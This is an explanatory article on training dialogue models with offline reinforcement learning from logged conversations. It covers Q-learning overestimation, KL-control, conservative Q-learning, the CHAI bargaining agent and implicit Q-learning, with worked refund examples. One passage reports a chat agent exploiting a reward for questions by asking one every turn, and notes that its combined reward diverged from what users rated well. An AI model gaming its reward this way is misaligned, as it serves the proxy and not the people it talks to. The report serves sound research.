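# Training dialogue models by offline reinforcement learning on logged conversations, and how their rewards are designed

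## Logged conversations as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. Most such programs learn by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has to learn a better way of acting from a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes, without trying out actions itself. In dialogue, the program is a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it learns from logs, which are stored conversations with reward labels.

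Researchers have treated task-oriented dialogue as a decision problem since the 1990s, as Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) recount in *CHAI*. Early systems chose an abstract move and filled in a template for it. Language models later let researchers apply the same mathematics to free text.

### A refund conversation

A customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent apologises and asks for the order number. She gives it, the agent issues the refund, and she confirms that the matter is settled. The shop gives that ending a reward of +1. If she had left and posted a complaint, the shop would have given −2. Every step before the end gets a reward of 0.

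*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary, which fits this exchange closely. The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the conversation so far. An *action* is what the agent does next, for now one whole reply. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return from the agent's second reply is 1, and the return from its first is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one followed by whoever or whatever produced the agent's side of the logs, perhaps human staff or an older chatbot. Nobody has that policy in written form, so developers approximate it by fine-tuning a language model on the logs.

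Suppose that many logged conversations reach the point where the customer has given her order number. In half of them the agent refunds her and she is satisfied. In the other half the agent recites the returns policy, and she leaves and complains. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s, which is 1 for the refund and −2 for the recital. The *value function*, V(s), is the expected return before the agent chooses an action. It is the average of Q weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. The *advantage* is Q minus V, which is +1.5 for the refund and −1.5 for the recital.

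The agent's first reply earns nothing by itself. Its value has to come from what follows, and a *Bellman backup* supplies it:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ the history after the customer's next message; where she might answer in several ways, the update averages over them. Under the behaviour policy, asking for the order number is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45. Q-learning, the classic value-based method, puts the best next choice in place of the average one:

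Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The same question is now worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is its value if the agent always issues the refund next, whereas the lower number reflects how such conversations went on average. Repeating the update over all the logs carries a reward at the end of a conversation back to its opening.

### Tokens or whole replies

Verma and colleagues treat each whole utterance as an action. Their agent, CHAI, sells second-hand goods, and the buyer is the environment. The reward, given when the conversation ends, is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if either party rejects the deal. Treating utterances as actions matches how people think of a conversation, but it makes the set of possible actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token replies. No program can score them all, so CHAI samples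 five candidates from a language model and ranks them with the Q-function.

The alternative is to treat each token as an action, as Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) did in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, the paper that introduced ILQL. The model then needs a manageable number of values at each step, one per vocabulary entry. Within a reply, transitions are deterministic because the next state is the old history plus the chosen token, which *From r to Q* (2024) writes as concatenation. When the agent emits the end-of-turn token, the transition becomes random because the customer's whole answer is added to the history, and the agent does not choose it. *Turn-PPO* (2025) attributes noisier value estimates to this alternation between small, predictable steps and large, unpredictable ones.

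Treating each token as an action also puts more steps between an action and its reward. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places a turn's reward on its end-of-turn token and zero on every other token, as do Snell and colleagues. If the refund message is thirty tokens long, the first twenty-nine get zero reward, and the backups must carry the +1 through each of them. The discount factor also applies at each token instead of each turn. With the γ = 0.99 that Snell and colleagues used, a reward one hundred tokens away keeps only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its size. Some token-level work, such as *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026), sets γ to 1, which removes discounting.

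There is no consensus on which unit is better. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues for whole sequences in multi-turn conversations because each step then corresponds to a real change in the environment and credit is easier to assign across turns. *ArCHer* (2024) combines the two, with a value model that judges utterances and a policy that learns token by token. The most direct comparison on logged dialogue comes from Snell and colleagues, who tested both units in a game where the agent asks questions about a hidden picture. The agent loses one point for each turn in which the dialogue does not yet identify the picture, and two more whenever its question gets a "yes" or "no" answer. Token-level ILQL scored −5.57 and took 5.1 seconds per dialogue, while an utterance-level version scored −5.89 and took 22.1 seconds. CHAI matched the token-level score in 12.1 seconds, but its results varied more with its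 settings. The difference in speed is much clearer than the difference in quality, and all of these models were built on GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards.

### What the agent cannot observe

Two customers can type the same complaint and want different things. One wants a refund, while the other needs a working kettle by Saturday and will dispute the charge with her bank if she does not get one. The same reply from the agent then leads to different outcomes, and the reason cannot be found in the conversation so far.

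A Markov decision process, the usual formal model in reinforcement learning, assumes that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next. The text of a conversation does not meet that condition, so Snell and colleagues treat dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state includes the other speaker's state of mind but the agent sees only the words. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) train an assistant that receives only the conversation, while the simulated user and the judges that assign the reward receive a description of the user's goal.

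The agent must condition on the whole history, because an early remark about Saturday may be the only clue to what the customer wants. ILQL trains on full token sequences rather than isolated steps for the same reason. Even with the full history, a learned value averages over all the customers who might have written those words.

### Four ways to train, and what each can learn

| Method | What it needs | What it can learn |
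|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | A live partner, human or simulated, and a reward for each new conversation | Replies that no log contains, since the model tries them and observes the result |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Logs, without rewards | The usual behaviour of the logged agents |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Logs with rewards | The behaviour in the best-rewarded conversations, mistakes included |
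| Offline reinforcement learning | Logs with rewards | Which choices lead to reward, and combinations of choices that no single conversation contains |

Supervised fine-tuning, which the reinforcement learning literature calls behavioural cloning, raises the probability of the tokens that the logged agent wrote. Filtered fine-tuning does the same after discarding most of the data. In the picture game, Snell and colleagues tried keeping the top 10, 20 and 30% of conversations by reward. Levine and colleagues define a learner as offline if it never adds conversations to its logs and talks to live users only after training ends. Many online methods also reuse old data, but they collect new data during training as well.

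The largest claim is in the last row of the table. Two more refund conversations illustrate it. In these, the shop also gives a reward of −1 when a customer demands a manager.

In conversation A, the agent opens politely, gets the order number, and then recites the returns policy. The customer leaves and complains. The rewards are 0 and −2, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. In conversation B, the agent first asks whether the customer dropped the kettle herself. She demands a manager, but gives her order number anyway and gets her refund. The rewards are −1 and +1, so the return is −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1.

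If the moment after the order number is treated as the same state in both conversations, the best choice there is the refund, worth 1. The backup then gives the polite opening a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the accusing one −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. An agent that follows these values opens politely and then refunds, for a return of 0.9, though no such conversation exists in the logs. Researchers call this *stitching*.

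Methods that copy the logged conversations do worse. Filtered fine-tuning on the better half keeps all of conversation B, including the accusation, and earns −0.1. Plain fine-tuning reproduces each opening and each ending half the time, so it produces the good pairing in one conversation out of four and averages −0.95. Even a value estimate can go wrong if it scores each opening by the return that followed in its own conversation, which is a *Monte Carlo* estimate. The polite opening then gets −1.8 and ranks below the accusation.

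The example depends on A and B sharing a state, which real conversations don't do, and here only B's history contains an accusation. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) make this objection more generally in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* They argue that recorded paths almost never cross outside small tabular problems, so stitching requires a network that gives similar values to similar states. They trained agents to move boxes around a grid and tested them on combinations of moves absent from training. Backups did slightly better, but Monte Carlo methods could also stitch, and enlarging the network mattered more than the choice between them. Even backups could fail when there were several boxes to coordinate. The agents learned online and handled no text, so the result applies to dialogue logs only by analogy. For stitching to work in the refund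 case, the network must value a refund to an annoyed customer much like a refund to a calm one, which is sound only if the two customers react alike.

More data and larger models may help imitation less. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare and Geist (2024) argue that reinforcement learning methods built on supervised learning should not be expected to stitch together parts of different trajectories, even with unlimited data and model size, although augmenting the data can help.

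How much offline reinforcement learning can improve on imitation depends on the logs. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, bounded how far each approach can fall short of the best policy. The bound for imitation contains the term (C* − 1)H/2, where H is the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), and C* measures how poorly the logs cover the best policy's choices. C* is 1 when the best policy produced the logs. Collecting more of the same data does not shrink this term, but it does shrink every term in their bound for a cautious offline method. However, they found that offline reinforcement learning has no advantage over imitation when the logs come from a perfect expert and the task has no helpful structure.

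### Why not practise on people, or on simulated people?

An online learner has to try replies to find out what reward they earn, and early in training many of them are bad. In the shop, real customers would be wrongly accused or promised refunds that never arrive. Suh and colleagues cite the safety risk of exposing people to undertrained models as one reason to avoid online learning. Levine and colleagues point out that live practice at the necessary scale may be prohibitively expensive, while a business that already employs human agents can record what they do.

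Simulated customers are cheap and put no real customers at risk, but they imitate people poorly. Verma and colleagues warned that an agent can exploit the flaws of a learned model of a person until the agent's language becomes unintelligible. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 paid participants with 31 language models in the customer's role on retail and airline service tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and changed course without objecting when the agent made errors, whereas people pushed back. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another.

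The mismatch also affects training. Suh and colleagues trained assistants against different simulators and had 283 people judge the results. Training against a language model told to act as a user produced no measurable gain, as people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. Training against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised the figure to 58%. The second result weakens Snell and colleagues' 2022 case for learning offline, which held that realistic simulators were largely intractable for rich dialogue. A useful simulator is evidently possible, at least for open-ended chat with a small assistant. But building one took a large number of human conversations, so a developer who takes this route still depends on logs.

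A model trained offline cannot learn from the conversations that its own replies lead to. Levine and colleagues consider a model that copies perfect replies and errs at a rate ε on histories like those in its data. Over H turns, the best upper bound on its total errors grows with H²ε. If the model could also collect correct replies for the histories it reaches itself, the bound would grow with Hε. At a 1% error rate and twenty turns, that is 4 against 0.2, ignoring constant factors. The offline bound is larger because one odd reply can lead to a conversation unlike any in the logs, where further errors are more likely. Value-based methods are also exposed to *extrapolation error*, a wrong value estimate for a choice that the logs do not contain, and offline training collects no new customer replies that could correct it.

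## Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed conversations, and the first repairs

In the refund example, the backup compared two replies, and the logs contained both. A token-level model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens at every position, and the logs usually contain just one of them. Ordinary Q-learning fails here because the maximum in its backup also covers tokens that no logged agent wrote. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried several ways of limiting the influence of those tokens, and each had drawbacks.

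### How the maximum selects errors

Suppose a logged agent wrote "I have issued your refund". After "I have", the Q-network outputs a value for every token in its vocabulary, but the logs show a result only for "issued", so training moves only that estimate towards a target. The network generalises from other examples to estimate values for "cancelled", "forgotten" and thousands of other tokens, and some of these estimates will be much too high.

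The target for updating the previous token, "have", is then the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the highest-rated token that could follow. That value is likely to be a large overestimate, and underestimates for other tokens do not cancel the error because only the highest value is used. The target for "have", which the agent wrote, can therefore depend on a token that nobody wrote.

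This happens even when all tokens are equally good. Suppose four tokens can come next, each truly leads to a settled refund worth 1, and there is no discounting.

| Candidate | True value | Estimate at the later position | Estimate one position earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Token B | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Token C | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Token D | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Largest | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

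The estimates at the later position average exactly 1, so the network has no overall bias there. But their maximum is 1.3, which becomes the target one position earlier. If the estimates at the earlier position scatter around 1.3 by the same amounts, their maximum is 1.6. Each further step back adds 0.3. After ten positions the largest estimate is 4, although no conversation of this kind can return more than 1. Discounting slows the growth but does not prevent it. With γ = 0.99, the excess can grow to 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30 in a long enough text.

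A larger vocabulary increases the overestimation at each step. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the largest of four averages about one standard deviation above zero. The largest of 20,000, the vocabulary size in the first dialogue experiments, averages about four standard deviations. A network gives related tokens related values, so real errors are not independent, and this calculation probably overstates the effect of adding tokens.

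The inflation also passes to the turn before. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) handle the last token of a reply by appending the user's logged answer to the history and taking the target from the estimated values of the first token in the agent's next reply. So if the refund message is overrated, the earlier request for an order number becomes overrated too.

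### Why the logs cannot correct the error

When a model learns online, overestimation partly corrects itself. The agent tries the overrated token, the customer responds, and the lower-than-expected reward brings the estimate down. Jaques and colleagues point out that overestimation even encourages exploration, since it leads the agent towards the choices it knows least about. Offline, the agent never tries the token, so no new reward corrects the estimate, and further passes over the logs only spread the inflated targets.

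*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to the choices that the backup evaluates. Every history in the backup comes from the logs, but the maximum can select a choice that the logs don't contain for that history. Unfamiliar histories become a problem only once the finished agent talks to people.

Ordinary Q-learning can fail on fixed data even without a large vocabulary. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) also tested their methods on a simulated cart that must balance a pole, a task with only two actions. They trained ordinary Q-learning on 10,000 recorded steps from a fully trained controller. It failed to learn, which they attribute to the expert's data covering too few of the alternatives. Kumar and colleagues report a similar result for soft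 actor-critic, a standard online method. Trained only on recordings of expert simulated robots, it scored between −1.9 and 0.7 on three tasks where plain imitation scored between 107 and 126.

Trained on chat data, the ordinary Q-learning agent of Jaques and colleagues produced strange phrases such as "where did you say to me?" and filled every reply to its 30-token limit. Overestimation only partly explains this, because the agent was also rewarded for asking questions and learned to ask one in every turn. An agent with perfect value estimates might have exploited that reward too.

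### Staying close to a language model

A language model already contains a good deal of information about which tokens are plausible. The method that Jaques and colleagues developed, which they named Way Off-Policy learning, uses this information to restrain Q-learning. They start the Q-network from a pretrained language model's weights and then penalise the new policy for departing from that model. The technique is called *KL-control*, after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy maximises

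E[r(τ)]/c − KL(q ‖ p)

Here τ is the sequence of tokens in a conversation, r(τ) its reward, q the distribution over sequences under the new policy, and p the distribution under the pretrained model. The constant c sets the exchange rate between reward and departure from the language model. At the level of a single token, the policy collects

r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the new policy's probability for the token. The log p term favours tokens that the language model considers likely. The −log π term favours variety, which matters because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

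Jaques and colleagues set c to 2. If the language model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the new policy raises it to 0.4, the two logarithms contribute log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and offsetting that takes about 2.8 units of reward. If the language model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the new policy chooses it almost every time, the contribution is about −13.8 and offsetting it takes nearly 28 units, so a modest overestimate of reward is no longer enough to make the policy favor gibberish.

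They also replaced the hard maximum in the backup with a softer one, in a variant called Ψ-learning:

Ψ(s, a) = r/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and, because each Ψ already includes log p, weights each token by its probability under the language model. If the four tokens in the example are equally likely under the language model, this soft maximum of their estimates is about 1.02, compared with 1.3 for the hard maximum. A token with a greatly overestimated value would barely affect the soft maximum if its probability were one in a million.

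Finally, Jaques and colleagues made the target pessimistic. They used *dropout*, a training technique that switches off a random part of a neural network at each pass. They ran the target network five times with different parts switched off and used the lowest estimate. Where the network has little data, the five estimates should differ widely, and the lowest should fall well below the average. A common alternative takes the lower estimate from two separately trained networks. They rejected it because it needs more memory and computation, and because it was unclear how to make the networks independent when both start from the same pretrained model.

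They set the discount factor γ to 0.5, which limited how far ahead the agent could plan. If this factor applies at every token, as their equations imply, a reward ten tokens away shrinks to about a thousandth of its size. The low value also limits overestimation, since the excess in the earlier example could then never exceed 0.6. But it fits poorly with their aim of maximising users' feedback over a whole conversation.

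### Rewards from users' reactions

An online shop can record whether a customer got her refund, but casual chat has no such outcome. Jaques and colleagues therefore computed rewards from the text. For the 2020 study, they compared 30 candidate measures with users' upvotes and downvotes on individual replies, and kept eight that tracked the votes. Neither conversation length, which was part of the 2019 reward, nor reply specificity was higher for upvoted replies.

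| Reward | How they computed it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | A model predicts which of 64 emojis would suit the user's message, and a weighted sum turns the prediction into a score | 0.10 |
| User laughter | Number of strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's message | 0.10 |
| Similarity of meaning | Closeness of the user's message and the agent's reply in a sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors | 0.15 |
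| Word similarity | Word overlap between the user's message and the agent's reply | 0.15 |
| Agent's questions | 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark | 0.10 |
| Agent's sentiment | The emoji-based score for the agent's own reply | 0.10 |
| Repetition within the conversation | Penalty for repeated words, ignoring very common ones | 0.15 |
| Repetition within the reply | The same penalty within one reply | 0.15 |

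The last four depend on the agent's own text, so the agent can raise them whatever the user does. Sentiment and laughter in the user's messages are harder to influence because they depend on how a real person reacts.

Because the reward comes from stored text, developers can define new rewards after collecting the conversations and train a separate agent on each one. Users' votes were a poor training signal because users found voting burdensome and did it rarely, whereas every message has a sentiment score.

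### The live tests

The logs came from a website where people chatted with more than 40 dialogue models, so the behaviour policy was a mixture of them all. The models differed in architecture and in training data (film dialogue and Reddit conversations). The site collected 46,061 pairs of user input and agent response, of which 45,179 remained after the researchers removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs. The dialogue model trained on these logs had 76.6 million parameters and could take in at most five past utterances.

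They then recruited 80 crowdworkers, who chatted with the trained agents for at least six turns each and gave 600 ratings. Each rating covered quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, all on seven-point scales. The table shows the total scores with 95% confidence intervals, the diversity scores, and the scores for positive reactions in the users' messages. The reaction scores are standardised, so 0 is average.

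| Agent | Total rating (out of 35) | Diversity (out of 7) | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained dialogue model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| KL-control with ordinary Q-learning | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Discrete Batch Constrained Q-learning | 10.17 ± 1.29 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with the pessimistic target | 9.38 ± 1.31 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
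| Ordinary Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

The two agents with KL-control did significantly better than the other three reinforcement learning agents (p < 0.005). Adding the pessimistic target alone to ordinary Q-learning raised the total rating by only 0.68, within the margin of error, and fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the language model's influence.

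KL-control repaired much of the damage done by Q-learning, but the pretrained model still received higher ratings than every agent trained from it with reinforcement learning. The gap was largest in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the limited logs led the agents to concentrate on a narrow range of high-reward conversations.

The reward also failed to match what people wanted. Ψ-learning drew the most positive reactions from users, yet they rated it well below the plain model. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents on one reward at a time, the agent rewarded only for avoiding repetition received a total rating of 15.48, close to the plain model's 16.03. The agent trained on manual votes received 14.53 and did not attract more upvotes than the others. Combining the rewards did not improve ratings in this experiment. All eight single-reward agents had higher average totals than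 the Ψ-learning agent trained on the combined reward, although the margins of error are wide.

In the smaller 2019 study, which used 14,232 logged pairs and 718 ratings from 90 crowdworkers, KL-control also beat the other offline methods. The study's highest-rated agent, trained on users' sentiment alone, received a total rating of 15.40. The appendix to the 2020 paper repeats this figure and lists 18.59 for the corresponding pretrained model.

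KL-control needs a second model's likelihoods throughout training, because every update includes log p. Snell and colleagues object that this complicates the system and adds another source of approximation error. If the language model assigns too low a probability to a useful reply, the penalty discourages the agent from using it. KL-control also needs a lot of tuning. Jaques and colleagues tried three sets of reward weights and three stopping points for each agent, and chose between them by chatting with the resulting models.

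Snell and colleagues also criticize earlier methods of this kind for unstable hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Their adaptation of Ψ-learning only partly supports this criticism. It did little better than plain fine-tuning in the picture game, but its scores varied fairly little between settings. They ran it with a different language model and reward, so the poor result does not show how well the original method could do with careful tuning.

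### Lowering the values themselves

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) deals with the overestimates directly. Kumar and colleagues designed it for offline reinforcement learning in general, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)] + ½ (Q(s, a_logged) − target)²

The last term is the ordinary Bellman error, which pulls the value of the logged choice towards its target. The first part of the penalty in brackets is a soft maximum over the estimates for all possible choices, so reducing it mostly lowers the highest estimates. The second part raises the estimate for the logged choice. The multiplier α sets the weight of the penalty relative to the Bellman error.

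Suppose the four estimates are again 0.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, and the logged agent wrote the token estimated at 0.7. The penalty pushes each estimate down in proportion to its exponential's share of the sum of all four exponentials. The most overrated token, at 1.3, has a share of 33%, so its estimate falls fastest. The logged token has a share of 18% but also receives a full unit of upward push, so its estimate rises, with a net push of 0.82 units.

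Snell and colleagues point out that when the actions are tokens, the bracket is exactly the cross-entropy loss that developers already use to train language models. It requires no second model or sampled replies. Kumar and colleagues say their version took about 20 extra lines of code.

The penalty guarantees a lower bound on the policy's expected value, meaning the average of Q over the choices the policy would make, but not on every individual value. Kumar and colleagues prove that a simpler version, which only pushes values down, makes every estimate in a logged state a lower bound on the true value if α is large enough. Adding the upward push gives up that guarantee, so choices that are common in the logs may have values that are too high. The bound on expected value is tighter, and it is the one that matters for keeping the policy from favoring choices whose rewards are overestimated.

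The same analysis shows how conservatism can suppress a good choice. Kumar and colleagues prove that the penalised values lead to a policy that maximises its return on the logged data minus α times a measure of departure from the behaviour policy. In a single state, the measure is

Σ π(a|s) [π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1]

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Return to the point where the agent can issue a refund, worth 1, or recite the returns policy, worth −2. If the logged agents issued the refund half the time, a policy that always does so has a departure of 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If they issued it once in a hundred cases, the departure is 99.

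With α = 0.01, always issuing the refund is still the best policy in both cases. With α = 0.05, in the case where refunds are rarer, the best policy under the penalty issues the refund only about 31% of the time, even though issuing it is clearly the better choice. The choice of α matters most when good behaviour is rare in the logs, which is also when a developer would most like to improve on imitation.

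The theory is little help in choosing α for dialogue. The α needed to guarantee a lower bound is smaller for states that occur more often in the data, but a long conversation history usually occurs only once. The basic proofs also assume that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in the data, whereas the logs contain only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary after any given history. Developers therefore have to find a workable α by experiment. Snell and colleagues found that choosing tokens from the penalised values alone required careful tuning, and the performance of per-token CQL varied more with its settings than that of any other method in their comparison.

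CQL's results outside language were strong. Kumar and colleagues tested it in mazes where a simulated robot has to combine parts of different recorded routes, the stitching described earlier. It scored 61.2 and 53.7 in the two medium mazes, where the best of the other methods reached 0 and 8. In the large mazes it scored about 15 and every other method scored 0. They also compared predicted values with the returns the trained policies achieved on three tasks. CQL's predictions stayed below the actual returns, while the other methods' predictions tended to be too high.

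Later researchers have tried to make the estimates less pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the one-step backup with one that uses several consecutive steps from the logs. This brings the learned values closer to those of the behaviour policy, so the method relies less on a penalty to limit them. They report consistent gains over one-step methods on a standard set of simulated control tasks, but whether these gains carry over to conversations is an open question.

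### Ranking whole replies

The bargaining agent CHAI avoids the problem by never asking for the value of an arbitrary piece of text. Verma and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on conversations between buyers and sellers. The language model then proposes replies, and the maximum in the backup covers only those proposals:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, aᵢ), for replies a₁, …, a_N from the language model

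With five independent candidates, the largest error averages about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with four for a vocabulary of 20,000. Fluent proposals also tend to resemble the replies the Q-function was trained on, so its estimates for them should be more reliable.

Jaques and colleagues had already tested a related idea, a version of Batch Constrained Q-learning (a method by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup) that sampled individual tokens from a language model and chose the one with the highest Q-value. It received a total of only 10.17 in their live test, and they describe its replies as close to random. They attribute this to the Q-network drifting so far from the language model that its estimates for realistic text no longer made sense. CHAI ranked complete replies and succeeded, but it also used a stronger language model and a task with a clear objective, so choosing between replies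 instead of tokens may not explain its success.

In the logs for CHAI, crowdworkers played buyer and seller for 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. Verma and colleagues replaced prices with a placeholder so that the agent could choose the wording and the price separately. For each reply, GPT-2 proposes five messages, and the system draws five prices. In the simplest version, prices range from 70% to 100% of the previous offer. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations. Always choosing the highest-scoring combination made the agent repetitive, so the system samples one instead, with higher probabilities for higher scores.

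Verma and colleagues built three versions. The first used only the proposals, the second added the CQL penalty, and the third learned which prices to propose, with a KL penalty to keep them near the logged prices. They tested each version as a seller in 200 negotiations against each of five simulated buyers. The revenue in the table is the average sale price as a share of the list price, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

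| Seller | Deals accepted | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI with the CQL penalty | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI with proposals only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI with learned prices | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Retrieval agent rewarded for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| Retrieval agent rewarded for fair prices | 72.8% | 0.54 |
| Retrieval agent rewarded for profit | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| Earlier end-to-end agent with reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |
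| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |

The comparison with GPT-2 alone is the most informative, because CHAI used the same language model. Adding the ranking system more than doubled the acceptance rate and tripled the revenue. The three versions of CHAI performed similarly, so Verma and colleagues conclude that combining a language model with a Q-function mattered far more than the form of regularisation.

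CHAI's advantage was narrower over the best of the retrieval agents, which He He and colleagues had built in 2018 with hand-designed categories of dialogue moves. CHAI with the CQL penalty closed significantly more deals than this agent, which was rewarded for long conversations, but the difference in revenue was not significant. These results are averages, and performance varied widely between buyers. The retrieval agent rewarded for fair prices beat every version of CHAI against both rule-based buyers, but sold nothing to a buyer trained with the same reward. CHAI was more consistent, though all five buyers were either built by He and colleagues or modified from theirs.

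Sixteen people then negotiated twice with each of three agents and rated them on fluency, coherence, relevance and resemblance to a human. CHAI scored 15.84 out of 20, GPT-2 alone 12.84, and the retrieval agent 11.25. This retrieval agent was the version rewarded for profit, which had performed worst of the retrieval agents in simulation. The ratings are good evidence that ranking improves on the language model alone, but weaker evidence that CHAI was better than the best hand-designed system.

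CHAI requires extra computation to generate candidate replies. Training needs candidates for every logged turn, which Verma and colleagues kept manageable by generating five per turn in advance and reusing them. In a live conversation, the agent must generate new candidates before every reply, which slows it down. The Q-function can only choose among these candidates, so if none of the five offers the customer a refund, the agent can't offer one. CHAI's separate handling of prices suits bargaining but would need to be replaced for most other tasks.

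Snell and colleagues built ILQL partly to avoid these drawbacks. It learns from the logged tokens with expectile regression, an asymmetric form of averaging, so its value training needs neither sampled replies nor a second model's likelihoods. It still uses a small CQL penalty.

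## How implicit Q-learning is applied to language models

ILQL adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL), a general method, to text. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed IQL's backup to improve on the logged behaviour without evaluating any choice missing from the logs. Conservative Q-learning evaluates such choices and pushes their values down, whereas IQL leaves them out of the backup.

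A simple way of leaving them out already existed. The SARSA backup (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses whatever the logged agent did next:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the logged next action. With an ordinary squared error, this backup trains the Q-function to estimate the value of the logged behaviour. An agent that then picks the highest-valued action makes only a single step of improvement, because it chooses better now but its values are based on later choices being as good or bad as they were in the logs. The request for an order number in the refund example got its value of −0.45 this way.

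IQL also uses only logged actions, but it estimates an *expectile* of their values, an average that gives more weight to higher values, rather than the ordinary average.

### An average that leans upwards

The ordinary average of a set of numbers is the estimate that minimises the squared errors. An expectile minimises a lopsided version of the same loss:

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

The error u is a value minus the estimate, and 1(u < 0) equals 1 if the value is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. Values above the estimate therefore get a weight of τ (tau), and values below it get 1 − τ. A τ of 0.5 gives the ordinary average, and a higher τ raises the estimate.

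Cho's *Expectile regression* derives this loss from a condition that is easier to calculate with. At the expectile, τ times the average distance to the values above equals (1 − τ) times the average distance to the values below. If the logged choices at some point are worth 0 and 10 and occur equally often, the expectile V satisfies τ(10 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V = 10τ. The table also applies the condition to the refund example, where the two logged replies are worth −2 and 1 and γ is 0.9.

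| τ | V when the choices are worth 0 and 10 | V after the customer gives her order number | Value of asking for the order number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Approaching 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

The top row matches SARSA, and the bottom row matches Q-learning with the maximum restricted to logged choices. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, in general, V never falls as τ rises and never exceeds the value of the best choice that the logged agents might have made. They also prove that V approaches that value as τ approaches 1.

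The gap between the rows widens with the length of the task. For example, a task might have ten choices in a row, each between a good option that continues the conversation and a bad one that ends it with no reward. If both options are equally common in the logs and ten good choices earn a reward of 10, then without discounting, V at the start is 10 × τ¹⁰. This is 0.01 for τ = 0.5, 0.28 for τ = 0.7 and 3.5 for τ = 0.9. In principle, even 0.01 is enough to rank the good option above the bad one, but small errors in a neural network can easily hide such a difference.

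Setting τ as high as possible would make the optimisation harder, as Kostrikov and colleagues note, and would bring back part of the overestimation that IQL is meant to prevent. In the earlier example, four tokens each truly worth 1 had estimates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. If all four were equally common in the logs, their expectile would be 1.08 at τ = 0.7 and 1.2 at τ = 0.9, compared with a maximum of 1.3. IQL is therefore safer than ordinary Q-learning mainly because it uses estimates for a few logged tokens instead of thousands of unseen ones.

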